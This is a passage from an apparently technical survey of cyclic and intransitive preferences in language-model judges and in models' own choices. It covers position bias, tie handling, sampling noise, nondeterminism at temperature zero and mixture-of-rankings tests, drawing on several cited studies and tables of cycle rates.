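The tie band matters even more for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of the instructions with the tie band but on only 0.25% to 1.99% without it. On the closest trio, it therefore produced fewer strict cycles than the stronger judge. Xu and colleagues explain that its verdicts depended mostly on the order of the answers. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias and leaves a value near 0.5. Any remaining preference may come from another fixed bias, such as one towards longer answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, because lengths form a ranking,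 even though it ignored quality.

Counting cycles treats slight and severe contradictions alike. If a judge gives A a 100% chance of beating B and B a 100% chance of beating C, its judgments form a cycle whether it gives A a 49% chance against C or no chance at all. Xu and colleagues therefore also used a graded measure, which uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict the probability for one pair from the judge's probabilities for the other two. For instance, if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, the odds are 4 to 1 for both pairs. Multiplying them gives odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 0.94. The measure repeats this for each pair and averages the distances between the predicted probabilities and the judge's actual ones.

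On this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than GPT-4-Turbo on every trio, scoring about 0.26 against 0.11 to 0.14, where 0 is a perfect fit. A judge can score above 0 without ever producing a cycle, because the measure tests whether the judge fits one particular model of choice, which is a stronger requirement than transitivity. In the example, a judge that gave A a 0.8 probability of beating C would still make transitive choices, but it would depart from the predicted 0.94.

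With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 68 instructions gave inconsistent results for the closest trio when ties counted. On 67 of them, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one verdict. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge also has intransitive criteria, but for this trio and prompt, only one instruction supports that argument. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict made the verdicts less dependent on order, but raised the number of inconsistent results from 68 to 153 and strict cycles from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist for each instruction made almost no difference.

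Cycles on single instructions almost disappear when verdicts are averaged over many instructions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots with one another and found no cycle in the overall results when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. When they used one verdict per pair in a random order instead of averaging four, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

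AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often they beat one fixed opponent, and the rankings still depended on which opponent was used. When each of the 20 chatbots served as the opponent in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Xu and colleagues instead fitted Bradley–Terry scores to a round-robin, in which every chatbot meets every other. Their ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes. The rank correlation rose from 81.4% to 85.4%, or from 95.0% to 96.4% when both methods corrected for the length of the answers.

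The length correction improved the ranking by 11 to 14 percentage points and the round-robin by only 1 to 4. The round-robin also uses ten times as many comparisons (190 pairs of chatbots instead of 19), so some of its benefit may come from more data rather than from its treatment of cycles.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports more recent rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates have a different baseline because the test excludes cases in which the third comparison cannot create a cycle, such as when B beats both A and C. If it excludes every such case, only chains such as A over B and B over C remain. A judge answering at random would create a cycle in half of them, so Gemini-2.5's rate would be less than a third of the chance rate.

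An average can also hide where the cycles are. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counted violations of transitivity separately for each document that its judges assessed for coherence. For every judge, the median document had none, while a few documents had many. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found large differences between judges, and between the qualities judged, on a standard set of summaries. Its method for combining the verdicts of several judges estimates how reliable each one is, and judges with lower estimates tended to have more cycles, with a correlation of 0.90. The cycle rate is therefore a useful warning sign, although it would not detect a judge with a consistent bias.

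### Cycles in models' own choices

In *Utility Engineering*, the options were 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models compared each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt. The share of randomly chosen groups of three options that formed a cycle was much lower in more capable models, and below 1% in the largest.

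Averaging over both orders is important for this result. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when offered $10,000, and the car in both orders when offered $1,000. *Utility Engineering* interprets the answers at $3,000 as indifference, and averaging turns them into an even split. The low cycle rate is also partly due to the options. Some are trivial, and others involve saving a child from a terminal illness, so many groups of three are easy to rank.

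Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices more consequential by requiring models to carry them out. They tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. In one experiment, a model chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it. The questions came from ten categories of 20, and each was paired only with the questions in the same position in the other categories. Each model therefore judged 900 pairs, which form 20 separate tournaments of ten questions. Again, more capable models produced fewer cycles.

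Position bias may account for part of that trend. Wang and colleagues put the two options in a random order and found that several models strongly favoured one position. Under this design, a model that always picked the first option would get the same results as a coin flip and would cycle in 25% of the groups of three. Wang and colleagues corrected their measure of preference strength for this bias, but they appear to have counted cycles in the uncorrected choices. If so, when two models have equally firm preferences, the one with the weaker position bias would look more transitive.

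*Do large language models rank moral values?* asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama 4 and Grok which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders. For each set, the study looked for a ranking of the seven principles that the model followed at least half the time on every pair. It found one for 36 of the 60 sets, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12 and 9 of DeepSeek's.

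However, a set of seven options contains 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any of them rules out a ranking. Coin flips would give a ranking in only about 0.2% of sets, so a result of 60% is far from random and compatible with a low rate of cycles per group of three. The study also read each choice from the probabilities of the answer's first word, with reasoning switched off, so the models might do better if they could reason first.

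Averaging each model's choices over its 12 sets removed the cycles for every model except Llama 4. Llama 4's averages still contained 11 violations among the 35 groups of three, more than the 8.75 cycles expected from coin flips. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. A transitive average is therefore poor evidence that a model's individual judgments are transitive, as the chatbot rankings of Xu and colleagues also show.

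### Ranking people for scarce services

Pokharel and colleagues studied judgments that are closer to decisions about a group. They asked three small models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1) which of two households seeking help with homelessness was more vulnerable, based on their records, and, in another test, which of two emergency patients to see first. The four datasets contained between 325 and 698 households or patients. The models compared a random 40% of the pairs in random order and could declare a tie.

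The coefficient of consistency was between 0.79 and 0.93, which, with this many people, corresponds to cycles in roughly 2% to 5% of the groups of three. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most on three of them, but its final rankings agreed most closely when Pokharel and colleagues repeated the procedure with a new random sample of pairs. The two measures can differ because a model can repeat the same cycles in every run and still produce a stable ranking, or have no cycles within any run but produce a different ranking each time.

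Pokharel and colleagues also found that the cycle rate hardly changed with the number of people. They formed the smaller groups by drawing people at random from the full set and reusing the comparisons they already had. The expected cycle rate in a random subset is the same as in the full set, whatever kind of errors a model makes. The constant rate therefore does not support their conclusion that, contrary to the Bradley–Terry model, the models' errors do not become rarer as people get further apart in the ranking.

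### Close options and stronger models

The rates found so far are hard to compare directly because the studies count different things. The table gives the rate that random answers would produce in each case.

| Study | What counts | Random answers | Rate found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, with ties | Any inconsistent result for a trio | 52% if wins, losses and ties are equally likely | GPT-4-Turbo 4.0–8.5%; GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.9–22.9% |
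| Xu and colleagues, without ties | A cycle in a trio | 25% | GPT-4-Turbo 0.3–2.9%; GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.3–2.0% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | A chain that the third answer contradicts | Up to 50% | 4.7–15.3% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | A cycle in a group of three | 25% | About 2–5% |
| *Utility Engineering* | A cycle in a group of three | 25% | Below 1% for the largest models |
| *Do large language models rank moral values?* | At least one cycle among seven options | 99.8% | 40% |

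Every rate in the table is well below chance, so the models' pairwise judgments contain a good deal of order, even in the studies that emphasise their inconsistency.

Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that cycles concentrate among close options. With GPT-4-Turbo, strict cycles were about eleven times as common in the closest trio as in the most widely spaced one. Across all trios of the 20 chatbots, both the cycle rate and the graded measure peaked where the differences in performance were smallest. Random errors would produce the same pattern, since a judge is most likely to be inconsistent when answers are similar in quality, so the pattern is not evidence that the judge uses an intransitive rule.

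Models can also be inconsistent about options that are far apart. Chawla and colleagues asked models to compare the populations of 50 American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treated Denver as one of the three largest and sometimes as one of the ten smallest. Of the groups of three that included Denver, 13.8% were inconsistent, compared with 5.7% of all groups. The model seems to have been confused about Denver in particular, not just unable to separate cities of similar size.

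Chawla and colleagues used a stricter standard than the absence of cycles. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. A model that makes each of the first two choices 90% of the time but chooses A over C 60% of the time violates this standard without forming a cycle.

Stronger models tend to cycle less. Both large studies of models' own choices found this trend, and *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) found that larger models were usually more consistent when they compared 100 search results two at a time. That study included ties in its count, which raises the maximum number of inconsistent groups for 100 results from 41,650 to 161,684, so its counts can't be compared with those of studies that allow only strict cycles.

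The trend has exceptions and depends on the task. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's violations exceeded those expected from a single noisy ranking by only 0.0002 on Chawla and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.0633 for the much smaller OLMo 3 7B. On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, the two models were almost equally inconsistent, at 0.0859 and 0.0924. Knowing the facts may remove most contradictions about city sizes, but it does not determine how to weigh a person's age against their profession. Size alone is a poor guide to consistency, since Gemma 4 31B scored 0.0329 on these dilemmas and was more consistent than either model.

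Stronger judges also tend to have less position bias, so studies that show each pair in a single random order probably overstate how much better stronger judges' preferences fit a ranking than weaker judges' do. A fair comparison between models would use the same options, present every pair in both orders and report ties separately. None of the studies in the table does this for both old and current models.

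### What carries over to judgments for a group

These results apply only partly to a model that reads ballots. Such a model can find the majority on each pair by counting, so current models may cycle less on small sets of ballots than on essays or moral dilemmas, though no published experiment has measured this.

Position bias is the cause most likely to carry over, because any question about two options has to put one of them first. It is less clear what would make two options close. For a model that counts ballots, a 3 to 2 majority might be harder to recognise than a 5 to 0 majority. For a model that adds up Borda points, the close pairs would be those with similar totals. These are not always the pairs with narrow majorities, so an evaluator could compare cycle rates on ballots where the two sets of pairs differ.

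The correct number of cycles also depends on the task. For text quality, evaluators usually assume it is zero. For ballots, it is the number of circular triads in the majority relation, which the same formula gives. A model can match that number and still be wrong if its cycles are among the wrong options.

Even a low rate of cycles can matter when there are many options. If 2% of a model's groups of three are cycles, the model would produce an average of 0.2 false cycles for five venues with a transitive majority relation, and 2.4 for ten. The share of panels affected would be smaller than these averages suggest, because one wrong answer can create several cycles. A false cycle matters most when it includes the Condorcet winner, because the model has then rejected that option in at least one comparison.

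## Separating sampling noise from stable cycles

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Some cycles arise only because the model happened to give its less common answer to one of three questions. These should disappear if an evaluator asks each question many times and keeps the most common answer, while stable cycles will remain.

### How often noise produces a cycle

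Suppose the true order of three options is A, B, C, and a model judges each pair wrongly with probability *e*, independently of its other judgments. A cycle can arise in two ways. The model may correctly choose A over B and B over C but wrongly choose C over A, which has probability (1 − *e*)²*e*. Or it may get the first two pairs wrong and the third right, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). These probabilities add up to *e*(1 − *e*). An error rate of 10% therefore produces cycles 9% of the time, and an error rate of 50% produces them 25% of the time, the rate expected from coin flips.

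An evaluator who doesn't know the true order can estimate *e* by asking each question twice. The two answers differ if exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, uses this relation to estimate error rates in people's choices. If someone reverses 18% of their choices when asked again, their error rate is 10%. The formula for cycles gives half the reversal rate, so noise alone should produce cycles 9% of the time, and a much higher rate would need another explanation.

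This shortcut assumes that all pairs are equally noisy. If the error rates are *e*₁ for A and B, *e*₂ for B and C, and *e*₃ for A and C, the chance of a cycle is (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)*e*₃ + *e*₁*e*₂(1 − *e*₃). With errors of 20% on the two neighbouring pairs and 5% on A and C, cycles appear 7% of the time. With errors of 5% on the neighbouring pairs and 40% on A and C, they appear 36% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. A cycle rate above 25% therefore does not prove that a cycle is stable.

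Noise can also make a Condorcet winner lose at least one comparison. With five options and an error rate of 10%, this happens about a third of the time. Such a loss does not always create a cycle. If the winner loses only to the runner-up and the other answers are correct, the model's answers fit a ranking with those two swapped.

### Repeating each question

The error rate, here and in the table, is the probability that a single answer differs from the model's most common answer on that pair. Taking the majority of nine independent answers reduces a 20% error rate to about 2%. The rate of cycles caused by noise then falls from 16% to about 2%, and the chance that the true winner of five options loses a comparison falls from 59% to 8%. If the model's most common answers themselves form a cycle, repetition makes that cycle more likely to appear.

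| Model's most common answers | Error rate | Chance of a cycle, one answer per pair | Chance of a cycle, majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a ranking | 20% | 16% | 2% |
| Form a ranking | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| Form a cycle | 20% | 52% | 94% |
| Form a cycle | 40% | 28% | 41% |

At an error rate of 40%, nine repeats hardly help, and the evaluator would need about 100 to bring the noise cycles down to 2%. It is therefore more efficient to start with a few repeats and add more for pairs whose answers remain split.

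The calculation also requires the repeats to be independent. Suppose a model misreads one question in five and gets that question wrong every time. Its error rate across questions is 20%, but nine repeats reproduce the same mistakes, so the cycle rate stays at 16%. A bias towards the option printed first has the same effect if the evaluator never changes the order. A model with a strong bias, asked to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A, will choose A, B and C respectively on every repeat, producing a stable cycle that comes from the printed order rather than the options themselves.

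A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. With ballots, the evaluator can measure both noise and consistent error, because the majority relation gives the right answer. If three of five team members prefer A to B, but a model asked nine times which option more members prefer answers B every time, its answers contain a consistent error and no visible noise.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures inconsistency by swapping the two answers in a pair and checking whether the verdict changes. A change can come from position bias or random variation. Repeating the question without swapping would separate the two, since any change between identical prompts must be noise. The paper's other measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a ranking, with ties allowed. It counts one reversed verdict as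 one error, whereas a count of circular triads can count it several times.

### Temperature zero and near-ties

Sampling noise depends on the temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. If the answer is a single token, this should match the majority answer over very many repeats, so one answer at temperature zero might seem enough.

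A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that a graphics processor that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The common explanation, that the processor's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore incomplete.

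Thinking Machines traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with demand. The batch size can change the order of the additions, so a model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

These rounding differences are tiny, so they change a one-token answer only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Judgments of close pairs are therefore the most likely to change. Longer answers are more vulnerable because one changed token affects everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and the number and type of processors could change a model's responses even when it always took the most probable token. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain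 of thought and a different answer.

A model can repeat a cycle perfectly even when each comparison in it is nearly a tie. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with 51% probability. At temperature zero, it produces the same cycle every time, just as it would if each probability were 99%. Repeated sampling at an ordinary temperature would reveal the difference, as long as the evaluator reports how the answers split and not just which option won.

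Some evaluators read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* did this and still found sets of choices that fitted no ranking, so sampling noise cannot explain them. It labelled the two options "1" and "2", and on average these labels together had at least 98% of the probability in every model.

Many of the preferences were weak, though. A model gave the higher-ranked option a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only 8 of the 60 sets. DeepSeek's choices usually fitted a ranking but never met this stricter standard. The method also works only when the answer is a single token and the developer discloses the probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude and all models that reason before answering.

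### Ties and lost information

Near-ties cause a different problem when evaluators record them as ties. Evaluators often handle order bias by judging each pair twice, with the options swapped the second time, and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discards information and that the resulting ties cause most violations of transitivity.

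Suppose a judge chooses A over B with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. The more likely verdict is A in the first order and B in the second, so the usual procedure records a tie. But the probabilities add up to 1.35 for A and 0.65 for B, a clear overall preference for A. *TrustJudge* adds the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both orders and takes the outcome with the highest total.

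Wang, Song and colleagues tested the method on chatbots' answers to questions from two standard collections. They counted a group of five answers as inconsistent if any three of them violated transitivity. Three answers violated transitivity if A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, or if A tied with B and B tied with C but A did not tie with C.

| Judge | Inconsistent groups of five, usual procedure | Inconsistent groups of five, *TrustJudge* |
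|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 24.33% | 6.01% |

Each group of five contains ten groups of three, so the rates per group of three would be lower. The models did not change, so the improvement shows how much of the measured inconsistency came from how the usual procedure combined two verdicts into one.

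It is harder to say how much of the improvement reflects better judgments. Removing ties reduces the number of ways to violate transitivity, whether or not the new verdicts are right. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 78.67% to 81.51% for GPT-4o and from 80.42% to 81.61% for Llama-3.1-70B. But this measure counted a tie as wrong whenever the human-checked verdict named a winner, so even breaking ties at random would have raised the score.

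*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a recent finding that ties drive 85–90% of transitivity violations, and argues that a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on close pairs. If two answers are equally good, split verdicts are accurate, and forcing the judge to choose may create a cycle even though it has no preference between the answers.

### Mixtures of rankings

A model satisfies *weak stochastic transitivity* if, whenever it chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. A model that follows one ranking and errs less than half the time on every pair satisfies this condition. A clear violation therefore rules out a single ranking with such errors, but it does not show that the model ever has cyclic preferences.

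Suppose that before each answer a model draws one of the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, with equal probability, and answers accordingly. For example, it might compare venues by price, distance or size, depending on the draw. These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, so the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Its majority answers form a cycle even though every ranking it draws is transitive.

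Repeating each question makes this cycle appear more often. If the model draws a new ranking each time it is asked, a single answer per pair produces a cycle 33% of the time, while the majority of nine answers per pair produces one 63% of the time. Repetition can therefore show that a cycle is not noise around one ranking, but it cannot distinguish a cyclic rule from a mixture of transitive rankings.

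A stricter condition can sometimes distinguish them. Let P(AB) be the probability that the model chooses A over B. If every answer comes from a ranking, and the mixture of rankings is the same for every question, the probabilities must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

This holds because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If 90% of the draws put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% do both, so the model must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, P(AC) must be at least P(AB) + P(BC) − 1, which is the same inequality rearranged.

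Since P(CA) = 1 − P(AC), the inequality also means that P(AB), P(BC) and P(CA) add up to at most 2, so the three choices in a cycle have an average probability of at most two-thirds. The mixture above reaches this limit. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, no mixture of rankings could produce its answers.

A model can violate weak stochastic transitivity without violating the triangle inequality, and vice versa. A model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each violates only weak stochastic transitivity. One that always chooses A over B and B over C but is evenly split between A and C violates only the triangle inequality. This second model could be following a single ranking and guessing on one pair, so violating the triangle inequality doesn't prove that a model follows a cyclic rule either.

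### The dispute over human choices

Psychologists ran into the same problem when they tested people. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that researchers had mistaken changes in people's preferences for intransitivity. Their example is a professor who meets a student at whichever place is closest to that day's classroom. Her choices follow a ranking each day, but she teaches in three buildings, so over the term her choices form a cycle.

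Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to the best-known evidence for human cycles, Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on gambles. Tversky had screened 18 volunteers, selected eight who seemed prone to cycles, and asked them to judge each of ten pairs 20 times. Six of the eight violated the inequality at least once, but only one violated it by more than sampling error could plausibly explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with three sets of five gambles and 18 people who had not been preselected. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the inequality significantly, and both came from the same person.

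One participant's choices fitted the mixture model perfectly on a set of gambles, yet they contained 49 cycles in 200 groups of three, about as many as coin flips would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that counting cycles is a poor test of transitivity. But a good fit can also be weak evidence of transitivity, since someone who chose at random would fit the model too. Coin flips satisfy the triangle inequality because they give the same choice probabilities for each pair as drawing every ranking equally often.

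Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for human intransitivity is weak, but objects that the triangle inequality has the same flaw as weak stochastic transitivity. Both use only the overall proportions for each pair. For example, two people could each judge all three pairs of the items A, B and C in 100 rounds. The first person's answers follow the order A, B, C in 33 rounds, C, A, B in 33 and B, C, A in 34. The second person's answers form a cycle in every round, 66 times in one direction and 34 in the other. Their proportions are almost identical and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality, even though the first person is transitive in every round and the second in none.

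His alternative, the *true-and-error model*, uses the combination of answers in each round. It assumes that a person's true preferences, transitive or not, stay fixed during a round and that their answers contain independent errors. Asking each question twice per round gives the error rates, as described above. The frequencies of the eight possible combinations then give the share of rounds in which the person's true preferences form a cycle. In one of Birnbaum's invented examples, with 200 rounds, the overall proportions are compatible with a mixture of rankings. But the combinations fit a person who has cyclic preferences in 66% of rounds and makes errors about 20% of the time, and no transitive version of the model fits them.

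Birnbaum also questions the statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues used, which treats a person's repeated choices as independent. In their data, 15 of the 18 participants gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the experiment.

For language models, the situation is almost reversed. If an evaluator asks each question in a new conversation with a fixed prompt, the model has no memory of earlier answers, so the repeats are close to independent. But nothing links the answers into rounds, so their combinations contain no information beyond the separate probabilities. Birnbaum's method would require asking all three questions in the same conversation. A cycle there would show that the model had not followed one ranking throughout, but the absence of a cycle could simply mean that the model had made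 its later answers agree with its earlier ones.

### Repeated judgments from language models

Chawla and colleagues applied these ideas to seven open-weight models. They asked about every pair of 50 items in four wordings and both orders, and repeated each version several times. To estimate what noise alone would produce, they scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning, requiring only that a larger gap never lower the probability. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared them with the real answers.

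The models violated transitivity more than the simulations did in nearly every case. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so it did not come from mixing different prompts. This is strong evidence that a single ranking with uniform noise cannot describe a model's choices.

The test gives weaker evidence of stable cycles, because it measures departures from the stricter standard described in the previous section, which a model can violate without forming a cycle. The simulations are also only approximate, because an item's average win rate is an imperfect substitute for its underlying score.

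Chawla and colleagues propose that the models draw on several rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own noise, and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, it predicted the answers at least as well as a single ranking did. On the self-driving car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to use almost five rankings. The idea is somewhat plausible, because in people's answers to these dilemmas they found one component that protects children and pregnant women and another that protects doctors and executives.

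But a mixture of rankings does not explain all the excess violations. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit to the same dilemmas used only one ranking, although the model's violations clearly exceeded those expected from noise. The same was true of Gemma 3 12B on the populations of American cities. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from errors correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

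*Do large language models rank moral values?* gives a less favourable result for mixtures. Only 13 of its 60 sets of choices fitted a mixture of rankings, while 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. With seven options, satisfying the triangle inequality is necessary but no longer sufficient for a mixture, so the study checked whether each set of probabilities was a weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings.

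The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Chawla and colleagues allowed noise within each ranking and tested whether mixing rankings improved predictions, while the moral study required an almost exact fit with no noise. A model that always chose A over B and B over C, but chose A over C only 90% of the time, would fail that test even though it followed one ranking almost perfectly. Most of the failures could therefore result from uneven confidence.

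The moral study also shows why evaluators should be careful about which repeats they combine. Averaging over all 12 sets removed most of the models' cycles. It also made Gemini's choices fit a mixture of rankings, which they had not done in any single set. But averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose that with one wording a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 90%, which fits the ranking A > B > C. With another wording, the figures are 20%, 90% and 0%, which fits B > C > A. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so the combined answers put A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that neither wording produces by itself.

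## Testing for effects of order, wording and other options

Repeating the same prompt removes sampling noise but not the effects of presentation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared language models as judges and found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, but was also among the most biased towards one position. To find such effects, an evaluator has to change the prompt in ways that should not change the answer.

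### How position bias creates and hides cycles

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt. In the extreme case, a model always chooses the first option. Its choices always form a cycle if an evaluator writes the three pairs as AB, BC and CA, and they form a cycle a quarter of the time if the order within each pair is random. But if the evaluator writes the last pair as AC, the model chooses A, B and A, which fits the ranking A, B, C.

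A model's bias toward the first option can produce cycles even when every option is listed first equally often. With five options, the pairs AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC, BD, CE, DA and EB put each option first twice and second twice. A model that always chooses the first option then gives every option two wins, which produces five circular triads, the most possible with five options.

A weaker bias can cause just as many cycles. Suppose A, B and C deserve scores of 3, 2 and 1, and a model chooses the first option unless the other is more than 1.5 points better. It always chooses A over C, but its choices in the other two pairs depend on the order. If each pair is shown in random order, its choices form a cycle a quarter of the time, when B comes before A and C comes before B.

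Position bias can also hide failures. A model that would otherwise choose C over A, completing a cycle, may choose A because the evaluator always lists A first. If A is the Condorcet winner, the same bias can make the model appear to have identified it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of its benchmark, since withdrawn. That version put the correct answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect.

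### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask about each pair in both orders and record a tie if the model's choice changes. A model that always chooses the first option then ties every pair, so it can no longer produce a cycle or a false ranking. The remedy doubles the number of questions and leaves some pairs without a winner.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 15 judges made the same choice when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 82% of the pairs in one collection of questions. Claude 3 Haiku did so for only 23% in another collection. Given the same prompt repeatedly, Haiku gave its most common answer 90% of the time, so noise cannot explain most of the reversals. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite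 and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Leaving even 18% of pairs undecided is a serious loss. If undecided pairs occur independently, all three pairs among three options have a winner 55% of the time, and all ten pairs among five options only 14% of the time. When the ballots form a tournament, every pair has a majority winner, so each undecided pair is one where the model failed to report it.

The remedy can also replace a cycle with a milder inconsistency. The model with the 1.5-point threshold now ties A with B and B with C, but still chooses A over C.

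Evaluators who want to keep more information can average the answers from both orders. Xu and colleagues found that, for GPT-4-Turbo, this gave 17% to 44% fewer inconsistent results than showing each pair in one random order. *BayesJudge* (2026) uses the answers from both orders to estimate the size and direction of each judge's bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges favoured the first position. Some newer judges favour the second. Of the 908 comparisons of summaries that *BayesJudge* classed as biased for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once.

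The direction of the order effect can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in that test, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the model favoured the first answer on a different set of questions. A correction for order estimated on essays may therefore be wrong for ballots.

Position bias is much weaker in the latest general-purpose models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the changes that occur when a prompt is repeated. The swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. It changed up to 24 in 100 for *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These changes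 occurred even though every prompt told the judges to ignore the order, so swapping is still necessary when a prompt includes that instruction.

These figures imply rough cycle rates. Suppose a model has a ranking, but a share *r* of its answers depends on the order of the options. If the evaluator chooses the order at random, half of those answers contradict the ranking, so the error rate *e* is *r*/2. The formula for noise, *e*(1 − *e*), then gives cycles in about 15% of groups of three when *r* is 37%, and in about 3% when *r* is 6%.

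Reversals may be more common when the options are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found this pattern, but it follows partly from their method. They calculated the quality gap from the same verdicts and counted a reversal as half a win for each side, so frequent reversals automatically make the gap look small. Xu and colleagues took the gap from a public leaderboard instead and still found that choices between the best and worst chatbots were the most consistent in three of their four trios.

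*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that the close pairs that cause most inconsistency often matter least for recovering an overall ranking. That argument does not apply to ballots, because a 3 to 2 majority decides a pair just as a 5 to 0 majority does.

### Asking which option is worse

If a model prefers A to B, it should name B when asked which is worse. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this property, along with transitivity and the effect of presentation order. Ten models compared summaries for coherence, documents for relevance and events for their order in time. The transitivity score is the share of randomly chosen groups of five items without a cycle. The table gives some of the results for summaries, in per cent.

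| Model | No cycle among five | Same choice in both orders | "Worse" agrees with "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 76.1 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1 | 59.9 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 84.9 |
| Random answers | 11.7 | 50 | 50 |

Mistral 7B looks almost perfectly transitive, although 40% of its choices changed when the order of the options changed. A model with strong position bias would produce the same combination if the options followed a fixed list order, so the transitivity score is weak evidence that Mistral had a stable ranking. Llama 3 and Mistral performed at about chance on negation.

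A model that fails the negated question may be choosing by position, or it may be overlooking the word "worse" and naming the better option. Asking both the original and negated questions in both orders distinguishes these causes. In the next table, the consistent model prefers A.

| Behaviour | "Better", A first | "Better", B first | "Worse", A first | "Worse", B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A | A | B | B |
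| Always chooses the first option | A | B | A | B |
| Overlooks "worse" | A | A | A | A |

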